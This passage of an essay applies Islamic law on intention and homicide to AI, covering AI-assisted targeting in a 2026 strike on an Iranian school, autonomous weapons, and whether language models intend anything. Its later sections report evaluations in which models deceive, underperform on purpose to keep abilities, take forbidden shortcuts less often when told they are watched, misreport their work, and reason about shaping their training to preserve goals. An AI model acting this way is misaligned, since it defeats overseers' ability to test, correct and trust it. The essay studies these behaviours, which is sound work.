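A right to return the laptop would make most of this unnecessary. Classical jurists let a buyer reserve a period to withdraw. Abu Hanifa and al-Shafi'i limited it to three days, while Ahmad accepted a longer one if both parties agreed. Hanafis also let someone who buys goods unseen return them after seeing them. But if her agent saw them before buying, his inspection counts as hers. On this point the student is better off if the Dot is a tool, because then nobody has inspected the laptop on her behalf.

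The app could also show her the model and price and wait for her approval. If she taps the button without reading the screen, the shop can still reasonably treat her tap as consent, but the same tap would not count as an intention to pay zakat.

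## Killing, and targets chosen by software

When an officer approves the wrong target, people die, and what Islamic law demands of a killer depends mainly on what he intended. *Homicide in Islamic Law* (2009) points out that the law books treat homicide more like a tort than a crime, but that neither label is adequate. After an intentional killing, for example, the victim's heirs decide whether to have the killer executed, take money or forgive him.

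### Five kinds of homicide

The reference article *Murder* lists the five kinds of homicide that Hanafi jurists recognise. A man who deliberately stabs another to death commits intentional homicide. If he deliberately hits someone with a light stick and the person dies, the killing is quasi-intentional, because he meant to strike but may not have meant to kill. A hunter who accidentally shoots a man dead kills by mistake. If a sleeper rolls onto a child and kills it, jurists treat him as if he had killed by mistake, although he intended nothing. Someone who digs a hole in the road kills indirectly if a passer-by falls in and dies.

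The table gives the Hanafi rules.

| Kind of homicide | Retaliation (execution, if the heirs demand it) | Blood money | Expiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Yes | Only if the heirs settle for money | No |
| Quasi-intentional | No | Heavier rate, from the kin group | Yes |
| Mistaken | No | Ordinary rate, from the kin group | Yes |
| Treated as mistaken | No | Ordinary rate, from the kin group | Yes |
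| Indirect | No | Ordinary rate, from the kin group | No |

Full blood money is a hundred camels or their value. The heavier rate is a hundred more valuable camels, and al-Shafi'i wanted forty of them to be pregnant. The killer's kin group pays over three years. If the killer is a soldier, Hanafis collect the money from the men on the same army pay register instead. Only the killer owes expiation. Al-Shafi'i required it even for intentional homicide, but Hanafis do not, because they consider that sin too grave for a fast to atone for.

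Shi'i jurists also recognise quasi-intentional killing. According to WikiShia, the killer does not face retaliation but must pay full blood money and fast for two consecutive months, or feed sixty poor people if he cannot fast.

Malik rejected this middle category because the Quran mentions only intentional and mistaken killing. He allowed retaliation when a man struck another in anger and the victim died, even if the attacker used only a stick and did not want him dead. He treated a fatal blow struck in play as a mistake. He made an exception for a father who fatally attacked his child without clearly meaning to kill, and required him to pay the heavier blood money.

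### The weapon as evidence

Ibn Rushd reports that Malik's followers saw nothing between intentional and unintentional killing, because a man either meant to kill or did not. The other jurists replied that only God knows what a man meant, so judges have to go by what they can see. They treated a sword as strong evidence of an intention to kill and a stick as weak evidence. Quasi-intentional killing is therefore more a way of dealing with doubt about whether the killer meant to kill than a third state of mind. The Islamic website Alukah gives much the same account, in which a man who killed with a stick pays a heavy fine but is not executed if nobody can prove that he meant to kill.

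Jurists who accepted the middle category, quasi-intentional killing, disagreed about which instruments prove intention. Abu Hanifa required a weapon, or something that cuts or burns as a weapon does, such as a sharp stone or fire. If a man dropped a boulder on someone or drowned him, he classed the killing as quasi-intentional. Al-Shafi'i, Ahmad ibn Hanbal and Abu Hanifa's own pupils Abu Yusuf and Muhammad ibn al-Hasan asked instead whether the instrument usually kills, as a boulder does. They could cite a case from Medina in which a man crushed a girl's head between two stones and the Prophet had him put to death in the same way.

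Their test seems the better guide to what a killer wanted. Abu Hanifa's is more cautious, which has some merit when a judge's mistake would lead to another death.

A cruise missile passes both tests, since it burns and tears bodies apart and usually kills anyone it hits. A judge would not need to ask whether the person who ordered the strike meant to destroy something. But the instrument shows only that he meant to kill, not whom he thought he was killing.

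### Mistakes of purpose and mistakes of execution

A hunter sees a shape in the bushes, takes it for a deer and shoots a man. His arrow went exactly where he wanted, and his mistake was about what he was shooting at. Jurists call this a mistake in purpose. Another hunter aims at a real deer, but his arrow misses and hits a man. That is a mistake in execution. (English terms can confuse matters: Alukah uses "mistake of fact" for the arrow that misses, while an English lawyer would use it for the man taken for a deer.)

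Both hunters owe an expiation, and their kin groups owe blood money. Classical manuals also give a military example of a mistake in purpose, in which a soldier shoots a Muslim he takes for an enemy. Something similar happened at the battle of Uhud in 625, when Muslims killed al-Yaman, the father of the Prophet's companion Hudhayfa, in the confusion. The Prophet wanted to pay blood money, and Hudhayfa gave it up as charity.

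A mistake about the target does not always excuse the killer. Al-Khiraqi, a tenth-century Hanbali, described the mistaken killer as someone doing what he was allowed to do, such as shooting game. A man who sets out to murder his neighbour and instead kills a stranger who looks like him is not excused. In war, the same condition would excuse an attacker only if he had a right to attack the target he thought he was attacking.

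### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the monitoring group Airwars identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children aged thirteen or younger. President Trump said in June that he did not think the United States was responsible. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

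The school had once been part of a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard in the same walled compound, but the two had been separate for over a decade. In 2019, an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool was not linked to the database the military uses to develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times, adds that people reviewed the building several times afterwards without correcting the database.

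American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into a single picture of the battlefield. It also identified which unit was best placed to strike each target. In public demonstrations, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a user selects a target that AI has detected, compares the available weapons and orders the strike.

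Maven's role in the deaths is disputed. In March, former officers and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that humans were at fault. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, grouped the strike with earlier American errors, including a 2015 strike on an Afghan medical facility that killed at least 42 people.

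Later accounts of the Pentagon's inquiry describe a larger role for AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) lists reliance on AI-assisted targeting among the causes, along with old intelligence and satellite images. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, draws on a Bloomberg investigation and adds that commanders had shortened the time for choosing targets.

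Palantir told Bloomberg that there was no evidence its software was at fault, and that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration. The newsletter also reports that some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, and that Palantir added such a check after the strike.

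These accounts are more compatible than the argument over them suggests. The false record predated Maven, and people had failed to correct it. But people have less reason to look for an error if they think a machine will catch it.

It is also unclear what the software proposed. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude model, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not know what role Claude had played in the strike on the school.

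Islamic law does not bind American officers, so applying it to them tests its categories rather than judging the officers. On most accounts, Minab was a mistake in purpose, because the database listed the school building as military and the missile hit that building. It would have been a mistake in execution if the missile had been aimed at the naval base across the way and gone astray, as Erfan's remark that the base was apparently the real target might suggest.

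In either case the blood money would be at the ordinary rate. Jurists generally also require an expiation for each person killed, and the killer cannot pass it to anyone else. If a single officer counted as the killer of 157 people and had no slaves to free, he would owe two months of fasting for each death, a total of 314 months, or about 26 lunar years.

### What an approver has to know

Al-Nawawi's handbook of Shafi'i law defines homicide as intentional if the killer intends the act, intends it against that person, and uses something that usually kills. Under this definition, an officer who clicks to approve a strike, knowing that a missile will follow, intends the act. Just as the hunter cannot blame his bow, the officer cannot say that the software killed the people in the building.

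Whether the officer meant the person is less obvious. Later Shafi'is explain that the killer must believe "the person" is a human being, so someone who shoots at what he takes for a gazelle has not committed intentional homicide. The answer therefore depends partly on what the officer believed about the target.

Suppose an officer studies a file that correctly places enemy fighters in a building, and approves the strike. He kills them intentionally, and whether he was allowed to depends on the law of war. If the file is wrong and the building is a school, the killing is a mistake in purpose because he read the file carefully. Now suppose he approves everything on a list, including the school, within a few seconds and cannot say afterwards what any of the targets was. He might plead that he thought they were all military, but that was a belief about the list as a whole, and he had formed no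 belief about the school itself.

A killing can count as a mistake even when the killer got his false belief from someone else. If a companion tells a hunter that there is a deer in the thicket and the hunter shoots a man, he has still made a mistake, provided he had some reason to trust his companion. The officer may have good reason to trust the list too. But he did not look at the picture on his screen, so he would have approved the school as a target even if the picture had shown a playground.

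Some later Shafi'is held that a man who shoots into a group, meaning to hit any one of them, has intended to kill each of them. An officer who did not care who was in the building would be close to that man. If he did care but trusted the list too readily, he would be more like a careless hunter. The classical scheme has no class for recklessness, so it would have to put him either with murderers or with people who killed by accident, and neither seems right.

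A rapid click is therefore enough to make the strike the officer's own act, but it does not show that he intended to kill the people who died. To intend that, he would need some idea of who or what was there. To form his own belief about whether the target was lawful, he would also need to know why it was on the list, and have enough time and information to refuse it.

### Seconds per target

In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, described Maven's benefits and promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as quoted in Briefly's *The Pentagon Is Using Palantir AI to Bomb Thousands of Targets*. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but officers worked in parallel and could prepare targets beforehand, so the average doesn't measure the time they spent on each. Still, Steven Feldstein, a former American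 official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target.

Similar complaints arose over Gaza. In April 2024, the magazine *+972* and its Hebrew partner Local Call reported on Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people as suspected militants. One intelligence officer said he spent about twenty seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that its analysts had to examine each target independently. If the officer's account is accurate, he checked something about each person, but being male is weak evidence of being a fighter.

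Even people who form their own view may drop it when a machine disagrees. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, a 2024 paper by Colin Holbrook and colleagues at the University of California, Merced, tested this in two experiments with 558 participants in total. Participants saw a quick series of aerial images, each marked as showing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to remember whether it had shown enemies or civilians and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant could change the decision. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their decisions in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to near 50.

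The experiment casts doubt on the assumption that adding a human being adds an independent judgement. Its figures cannot be carried over to a military headquarters, because the participants were not officers and the task was a hard test of memory. The result does not show that the participants stopped intending anything. Someone who sincerely changes his mind on bad advice and then fires is acting on a belief, and in a real strike that would be a mistake in purpose.

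An approver also needs to know how reliable the machine is. Military Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. The system has probably improved since then, but an officer who knew of such a figure could hardly defend himself by saying that he relied on the machine to identify a building.

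More time would not necessarily have saved the school. An officer who spent an hour on the file would still have found the building listed as military, unless he also had the analyst's note or a newer picture. A satellite image from 2018 already showed painted walls and a football pitch. Some targeting experts suggest automatically checking targets against public services such as Google Maps. Larry Lewis, who used to advise the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies more in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards than in whether a human or a machine decides.

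### Analysts, crews and commanders

The officer who approves a target relies on the people who described it. Classical jurists faced a comparable problem with witnesses. Two men once testified before 'Ali that a man was a thief, and 'Ali had the man's hand cut off. They then brought someone else and said they had been mistaken and this was the thief. 'Ali made them pay compensation for the hand and said he would have cut off their hands if he had known they had lied on purpose.

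By this reasoning, people who supply false information in good faith can owe money for what others do with it. That liability could extend to whoever kept the school on record as a military site. It less clearly extends to Palantir, whose defence is in effect that it never vouched for the data. The software itself cannot count as a witness, because a witness has to be someone who can be held to his word.

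The crew that launches a missile may know only the target's coordinates. When a ruler orders an executioner to kill an innocent man, Shafi'i and Hanbali jurists hold the ruler responsible if the executioner does not know that the order is unjust, because people may normally assume that a ruler's orders are lawful. If the executioner does know, he is responsible himself. Under this rule, the sailors who fired on Minab would be excused more easily than the officer who chose the target.

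Jurists also considered weapons operated by several people. Al-Nawawi's handbook describes ten men operating a mangonel, a kind of catapult, whose stone flies back and kills one of them. The kin groups of the other nine owe nine-tenths of the blood money, because the dead man contributed to his own death. The crew's aim still matters even though they share responsibility. If the stone kills a bystander they did not aim at, the killing is a mistake. If they did aim at him, it is intentional, provided that such a shot was likely to hit.

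A state can pay compensation for killings by its commander even when it disowns them. The Prophet sent Khalid ibn al-Walid to the Banu Jadhima tribe, who tried to say that they had accepted Islam but used the wrong word. Khalid had some of them killed. The Prophet declared before God that he had no part in it, and sent 'Ali to pay the blood money.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

At Minab, people still gave the order. *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI* (Al Qubaisi, 2025) defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention once someone has activated it. Mines are an early example of a weapon that works unattended.

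Under the Hanafi scheme, laying a mine seems much like digging a hole in the road. The soldier who lays it kills indirectly, so the death would require blood money but no retaliation or expiation. If jurists classed autonomous drones in the same way, an army could reduce its officers' liability by taking them out of the decision. Jurists could avoid this odd result by comparing the drone to an arrow, since whoever shoots an arrow kills directly, although an arrow, unlike the drone, does not choose whom to hit.

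Muhammad and Rahmani, in *Autonomous Weapons without Responsibility*, reject autonomous weapons under international humanitarian law and Islamic law. They argue that the duties to distinguish civilians from fighters and to keep harm proportionate presuppose a human being, as does a commander's responsibility for his forces. *The Proliferation of Autonomous Offensive Weapons in Islamic International Humanitarian Law*, a Persian article, holds that the Quran, the traditions and reason forbid the spread of these weapons. It does not claim a consensus of jurists, because earlier jurists left no explicit text on the subject. Saputra and Daipon (2026), in *Autonomous Warfare and Moral Dilemmas*, propose a framework for limiting AI in war.

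Muhammadin (2020) notes in *Islamic Laws of War and International Humanitarian Law* that jihad, which includes armed warfare, is a highly valued act of worship. When someone asked the Prophet about men who fight for plunder, for fame or to be seen, he answered that only a man who fights to make God's word supreme is fighting in God's cause. A drone's inability to meet that condition is a weak objection to using one, because a soldier who fights for plunder earns no reward either, and nobody concludes that he murders every enemy he kills.

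A defender of autonomous weapons can answer Muhammad and Rahmani that a human is still responsible, because a commander ordered the system into use and intended what it was built to do. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on such weapons is compatible with this view, since it called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not mean a human decision about each target. The hunter who sends a dog does not choose the deer either, but he can accept any deer, whereas a commander may kill only some of the people his weapon might find.

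Ibn Qudama discusses a closer case, in which a man shuts another in a narrow pit with a lion. If the lion kills the victim, he holds, the man has committed intentional homicide. The lion chooses to attack, but in a pit the outcome is hardly in doubt. Abu Hanifa would not allow retaliation here. On Ibn Qudama's view, a person can intend a killing that something else chooses to carry out, as long as he can predict whom it will kill. A commander who sends a drone after one man in an empty desert could meet that standard. If he releases a hundred drones over a city to attack whatever matches a description, he can foresee that people will die, but who they are depends on who matches the description.

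The twelfth-century Hanafi jurist al-Marghinani allowed soldiers to shoot at an enemy sheltering behind Muslim children or captives, provided they meant to hit the enemy. He reasoned that soldiers who could not separate the two groups with their arrows could still do so in their intention. A commander could form the same intention when he orders an autonomous system into use, before it has found anyone. But al-Marghinani's soldiers can see the children and have to decide whether to shoot anyway, a decision that a commander who has left the search to a machine may never face.

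## Language models that appear to have intentions

In the cases so far, jurists could assume that the machine had no intention and look for a person who did. Many Muslim writers on AI share this assumption. Rehman and Khalid (2026), in *Conscience after Code*, build an account of human conscience from niyya and related ideas, and hold that AI "cannot inherit moral authority". But AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence*, want jurists to check whether AI systems are mere tools or need new rules. The answer might depend on how far a system decides for itself, whether it keeps learning, and whether it produces results its programmer neither intended nor could foresee.

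People who build and test language models already describe them as having aims. Anthropic reported that rare misbehaviour by its model Claude Opus 5, found in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs, served to complete the user's task and not "any independent goal". Jurists drew a similar distinction for hunting dogs, which had to catch the hare for their master and not for themselves. But saying that a dog or a model has an aim may be a much weaker claim than saying that it has a niyya.

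### The argument from kalam

*Kalām, Humans and AI* defends the usual assumption at length, using kalam, or classical Islamic theology. It starts from 'Abd al-Jabbar's description of an accountable person as living, capable, knowing and willing. God imposes an act only on someone who can do it, knows how to, and can make it happen in one way rather than another. The person must also know what God has told him to do.

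According to the paper, AI does not meet these conditions. For the Mu'tazila, people use reason to recognise God and tell good from evil, as well as to draw conclusions, and a program that processes data has no orientation toward God or the good. The paper adds that only God gives the soul, which is the basis of consciousness and moral direction. A person's act belongs to them because it comes from intention and conscious choice, whereas a machine's outputs only look like decisions.

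No benchmark could test the paper's premise that God gives souls to human beings and not to computers. But several of its factual claims about software were already out of date when it appeared in June 2026. It says that most existing AI is narrow, with each system performing one specific task, and that AI struggles to generalise beyond its training data and lacks robust causal reasoning, adaptability and long-term memory. Some of the critiques it relies on date from 2019 and 2021.

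The claim about narrowness doesn't fit the language models the paper describes, which translate, write code and hold long conversations. As for generalising, the paper mentions that AI has proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades or centuries. A model could not have copied those proofs from its training data. The paper also denies that AI deliberates, but coding agents now plan, test the result and change their approach, sometimes hundreds of times in one task, which is at least the outward form of deliberation.

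These errors matter less because 'Abd al-Jabbar held that only a living thing can be capable of acting. A model could reason as well as any jurist and still not meet that condition. But he also argued that God must be living because God knows and has power, and whatever knows and has power is living. Someone who thought a language model really knew things and could act on them could conclude by the same inference that it was alive. Most people would rather deny that the model knows anything, but they would then need an account of knowledge that rules it out for a reason other than its not being alive. The Basran Mu'tazila could also object that life in creatures requires a suitable kind of body.

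The paper distinguishes God's creation from origination, in which creatures make something from what already exists. It first doubts that AI originates anything in the way humans do, but later concedes that it does. For the Mu'tazila, people are agents because they originate their own acts. If AI originates its outputs, a Mu'tazili needs another reason to deny that it acts, and the most obvious one left is that it has no intention. The paper mostly asserts that AI has no intention, and the strength of that claim depends largely on what would count as evidence against it.

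### A causal definition

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define intention without mentioning souls or experience. Their definition aims to capture the reason an agent chooses one action over another. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided the outcome were guaranteed under that other action. For example, Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway.

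In another of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose he values the payout at 100 and the garage at 10, and does not care about the car. Burning the garage is then worth 90 to him.

| What would happen even if Bob did nothing | Value to Bob of burning the garage | Value to Bob of doing nothing | Does he intend that outcome? |
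|---|---|---|---|
| He gets the insurance money | 90 | 100 | Yes |
| Alice's car burns | 90 | 0 | No |

Under this test, an agent intends an outcome if U(act) ≤ U(alternative, with the outcome guaranteed), where U is the value to the agent. The full definition uses expected values based on the agent's own beliefs. It also requires the smallest set of outcomes, and of circumstances, that satisfies the inequality, so that accidental extras do not count as intended.

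Parts of Ward and colleagues' account resemble what Muslim scholars said about niyya. In another example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not intend this death because he did not know who the pedestrian was. Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intend only what it believes it can affect. Ibn Rajab's scholars similarly said that a person can want God's forgiveness but cannot intend it. However, they limited intention to a person's own acts, whereas Ward and colleagues extend it to results.

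The definition also resembles al-Ghazali's method of sorting motives by asking what a person would have done without one of them, but the two can give different results. Suppose a man gives to a poor family. Feeding them is worth 8 to him, his neighbours' admiration is worth 2, and the gift costs him 5, so giving is worth 5 overall. If somebody else were certain to feed the family, giving would still be worth 5 but keeping his money would be worth 8, so he would keep it. He therefore intends to feed them. If the neighbours were certain to admire him anyway, keeping his money would be worth only 2, and he would still give. Guaranteeing both outcomes would also remove his reason to give, but guaranteeing that the family is fed is enough, so the smallest set doesn't include the admiration. By this definition he does not intend to be admired, although al-Ghazali still counts the admiration as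 a taint because it helps to move him.

The definition also leaves out harm that an agent foresees but does not want. If a man puts a bomb on a plane to collect insurance on the aircraft, by this definition he does not intend the passengers to die. Most classical jurists would still call it intentional homicide, because he knew people were on board and used something that usually kills. So even a perfect measure of functional intention would not answer every question jurists ask about intention.

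### Tests on a game-playing program and GPT-4

Nobody can read a machine's values from a table like Bob's, so Ward and colleagues give a second version of the definition, based on behaviour. It tests whether the system changes what it does when an outcome is guaranteed. The two versions agree if the system makes the best choice in all circumstances and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

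One test uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to the right and collects a coin. Researchers trained one program on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they later put the coin directly in front of it, the program carried on to the end of the level, so it had not been running there for the coin. Another program, trained on levels with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end once it had a coin in front of it. On the original levels, the two programs would have looked much the same. Similarly, jurists use niyya to tell the noon prayer from the afternoon prayer because the two look alike from the outside.

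Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4, a model from 2023, by changing the prompt. When a user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, the model told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it told him to take the aspirin unless he was allergic to it. The first answer therefore seems to have been partly intended to get him help. In another trial, the researchers told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, but stopped if the user had already mentioned a banana and continued if the user mentioned an apple instead.

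In a third trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that the model had intended to teach him to make explosives, but that conclusion needs more evidence. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, just as Louis did not recognise his uncle. Or it may have recognised them from the start, and the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful.

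This is a serious weakness, because any sentence that guarantees an outcome may also give the model other information. The behavioural test is also so broad that a thermostat passes it, since it switches off the heating if the room is already warm. Ward and colleagues reply that talk of intention becomes more appropriate the better a system fits the model of a rational agent. They leave open how well language models fit it.

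### Evidence from newer models

Tests of newer models show that the models' behaviour depends on goals and circumstances, but these tests usually leave out a step that Ward's test requires, which is to guarantee an outcome. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, from 2025, found that the goals stated in GPT-5's instructions strongly affected how often it deceived people. In some runs, the model deliberately did badly on a test so that nobody would remove abilities it needed for a long-term goal.

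peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. The study took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

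The result suggests that Fable 5.2 changes its behavior when it is watched, but doesn't show what the model intended to achieve with the shortcut. A tester could use Ward's method to find out, by guaranteeing the model a passing score whatever it submitted. If the model then did the work honestly or stopped working, it had probably taken the shortcut to get the score.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a figure from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of automated audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity linked a concrete choice it made with its treating the situation as a test. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36 per cent. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about which way this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or by how much.

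These readings are evidence that something inside the machine corresponds to an apparent decision. But awareness of a test is closer to knowledge than to will, and al-Ghazali identified intention with the will. The essay *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* similarly distinguishes a model's ability to explain an action's consequences from the influence of that knowledge when the model acts. It suggests that in some recent incidents models had the knowledge, but it did not restrain them.

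### GLM-5.3 and its own training

The most suggestive cases concern models that consider their own training. Developers train a model partly by reinforcing some of its outputs, which makes it more likely to behave the same way later. Højmark and Newman reviewed ordinary tests of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, for the evaluator Apollo Research. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026), they reported that the model occasionally reasoned about this process unprompted, even in tasks that mentioned neither training nor future models.

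For example, the model sometimes reasoned that a bad action now might be reinforced, making similar actions more likely. When deciding what to do, it also considered what kind of agent to be in later situations. Al-Ghazali similarly thought that people's acts shape their hearts.

Højmark and Newman worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, keep those goals, and pursue them afterwards. In their examples, though, GLM-5.3 seemed to think it was protecting goals that its developers wanted it to have. They guess that the habit came from elaborate reasoning about tests and rewards during training. If so, the model's apparent concern for its future character may have begun as a way to get a better score.

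Reasoning of this kind can be hard to interpret. Suppose a model in training believes that one answer is right but that its trainers expect another. It reasons that giving the expected answer will prevent training from making it less honest, and it gives that answer.

The written reasoning would not settle why the model chose that answer. It might have wanted to protect its honesty, or it might have wanted the reward and produced a respectable reason for its choice. In principle, Ward's test could separate these explanations. Suppose the model were convinced that its honesty was safe whatever it said. If it then gave the answer it believed right, its original purpose was probably to protect its honesty. If it still gave the expected answer, the reward would be a better explanation.

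Such a test would be difficult to run because the model might not believe the guarantee. OpenAI reports that after long training for ability, one of its experimental models reasoned about tests so elaborately that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in training. Muslim scholars faced a simpler version of this problem with worshippers who recited an intention they did not have.

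Even if the model did mean to protect its honesty, a person could not easily defend the same act that way. On al-Ghazali's view of good intentions, someone who gave an answer he believed false in order to stay honest would still have done wrong.

### Floridi and Sanders against Johnson

Secular philosophers have argued for two decades about whether a moral agent needs a mind. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argue that it does not. They define an agent as something that interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which it does so. They consider it a moral agent if it can also cause moral good or evil. Their example is search-and-rescue dogs, which save lives although the search is only a game to them.

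They separate being the source of a good or bad action from being responsible for it, much as 'Abd al-Jabbar did for sleepers, and do not conclude that anybody should blame a program. People can modify, disconnect or delete a harmful program instead of punishing it. On this view, if GLM-5.3 did harm, its developers could identify it as the source and retrain it without deciding whether it had intended anything.

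Deborah Johnson argued in *Computer Systems* (2006) that computers are moral entities but not moral agents. She thinks a moral agent must have mental states, including an intention to act, which computers lack. Computers have a kind of intentionality, in that they are directed at doing certain things, but it comes from the designer, who builds the system to respond to inputs in particular ways, and the user, who provides the inputs. This is close to Usmani's view that the act of a slaughter machine belongs to its user.

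People who object to calling a program a moral agent fear that its makers may then find it easier to blame the program. Their opponents worry that those who insist on finding a human intention behind every harm may have little to say about a harm that nobody intended and no single person caused.

GLM-5.3 is a harder case for Johnson than the computers of 2006. If Højmark and Newman are right about the cause, its reasoning about its own training was a by-product that nobody designed. Johnson could answer that designs often have results their designers did not foresee, and that the developers still chose how to train the model and released it. This is a good reason to hold them responsible, but it is less helpful for predicting what the model will do next. For that, an evaluator would learn more from finding out what the model is trying to preserve than from asking what its developers intended.

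### Which parts of niyya a machine could have

Niyya serves partly to determine which act somebody is performing, and functional intention could probably do this too. Suppose an AI agent sends 250 from a nurse's account to a charity to which she owes both zakat and the repayment of a loan. She could find out what the payment is for by telling the agent that she has already paid her zakat. If it cancels the payment, it was paying zakat. If it cancels only when she says that she has repaid the loan, it was repaying the loan. Unlike a reference number, the agent's aim explains why the money moved and would stop the payment once it was no longer due. The zakat would still need the nurse's own intention, because the duty is hers.

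Devotion to God is much harder to reproduce in a model. An engineer could instruct a model to please God in everything it does, and it might follow the instruction consistently. But Ward's definition covers only acts done to bring about some outcome, and worship is not always done for that reason. In a well-known hadith, 'A'isha asks the Prophet why he prays at night until his feet swell, when God has already forgiven him. He asks in reply whether he should not be a grateful servant. Forgiveness was guaranteed and he went on praying, so by Ward's test he was not praying to be forgiven. The test cannot be applied to his gratitude, because nothing else could have expressed it for him and so made his prayer unnecessary.

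A broader definition of intention might count gratitude as a reason for acting without treating it as an outcome. Anyone using that definition would then have to explain how a machine's gratitude differs from sentences about gratitude. On the classical view, the difference lies in the heart, and God is its final judge. Some philosophers would say it lies in conscious experience, which nobody knows how to test for in a language model.

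Functional intention does not make a machine accountable either. Muslims believe that God holds both humans and jinn to account, so being nonhuman does not by itself exempt a machine. The jinn are invisible beings made of fire, and in the Quran a group of them hear a recitation and believe. They are accountable because God addresses them and they can understand. No revelation addresses computers, and for an Ash'ari, who derives every duty from God's commands, that would be enough to conclude that computers are not accountable.

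The Mu'tazila hold that reason alone reveals some duties, so a person who has never heard of a prophet still ought not to lie. If a machine really knew that lying was evil and could refrain from it, it is hard to see why it would need a revelation before it had a duty to be honest. *Kalām, Humans and AI* prefers the Mu'tazila because they take reason and human agency seriously. For the same reason, they would find it harder than the Ash'aris to exclude a machine that could reason about right and wrong from having duties. They would have to argue that it has no duties because it is not alive, or show that what it has is not knowledge.

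### A record of a machine's intentions

In *Exploring the Potential of Blockchain Technology for AI Accountability*, Ramli (2025) proposes a system called "Raqib and Atid", after the two angels who record each person's deeds. The system would log an AI's internal processes as its thoughts, its planned actions as its intentions, and what it did as its actions. A blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter, would preserve the log for a metaphorical Day of Judgement at the end of the AI's working life.

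A planned action is not quite an intention in either al-Ghazali's sense or Ward's. The plan "Send 250 to the charity on the first of the month" leaves out why the agent would send the money. Ramli partly allows for this by proposing to infer the AI's goals from how its output would change if its input were different. This is similar to Ward's behavioural test and would reveal more than a list of plans. Ramli admits that defining an AI's intention is still an unsolved problem.

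A blockchain can show that nobody has changed an entry, but not that the entry was true. When peralice checked some of Fable 5.2's solutions, the numbers in the model's account of its work differed slightly from those in its code. If the model had written its own log, a blockchain would have preserved the false numbers. Readings of the model's internal activity might be more reliable than its statements, but researchers still have to interpret those readings.

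Judging an agent by a record of its plans can also be unfair if the agent changes its mind. In another hadith, God credits a good deed to someone who plans a bad one and then gives it up for His sake. A log could show that an AI considered a shortcut and rejected it, and an auditor who counted every bad plan as an offence would be using a stricter standard than the one in this hadith.

Ramli would reward an AI for ethical actions and penalise it for unethical ones. This could train it to protect its record. Fable 5.2 took far fewer shortcuts when its prompt included a notice that its behaviour was being measured, and a system informed of a permanent log might behave well only where its actions were logged. Muslim writers on sincerity had the same worry about people who pray more carefully in front of others.

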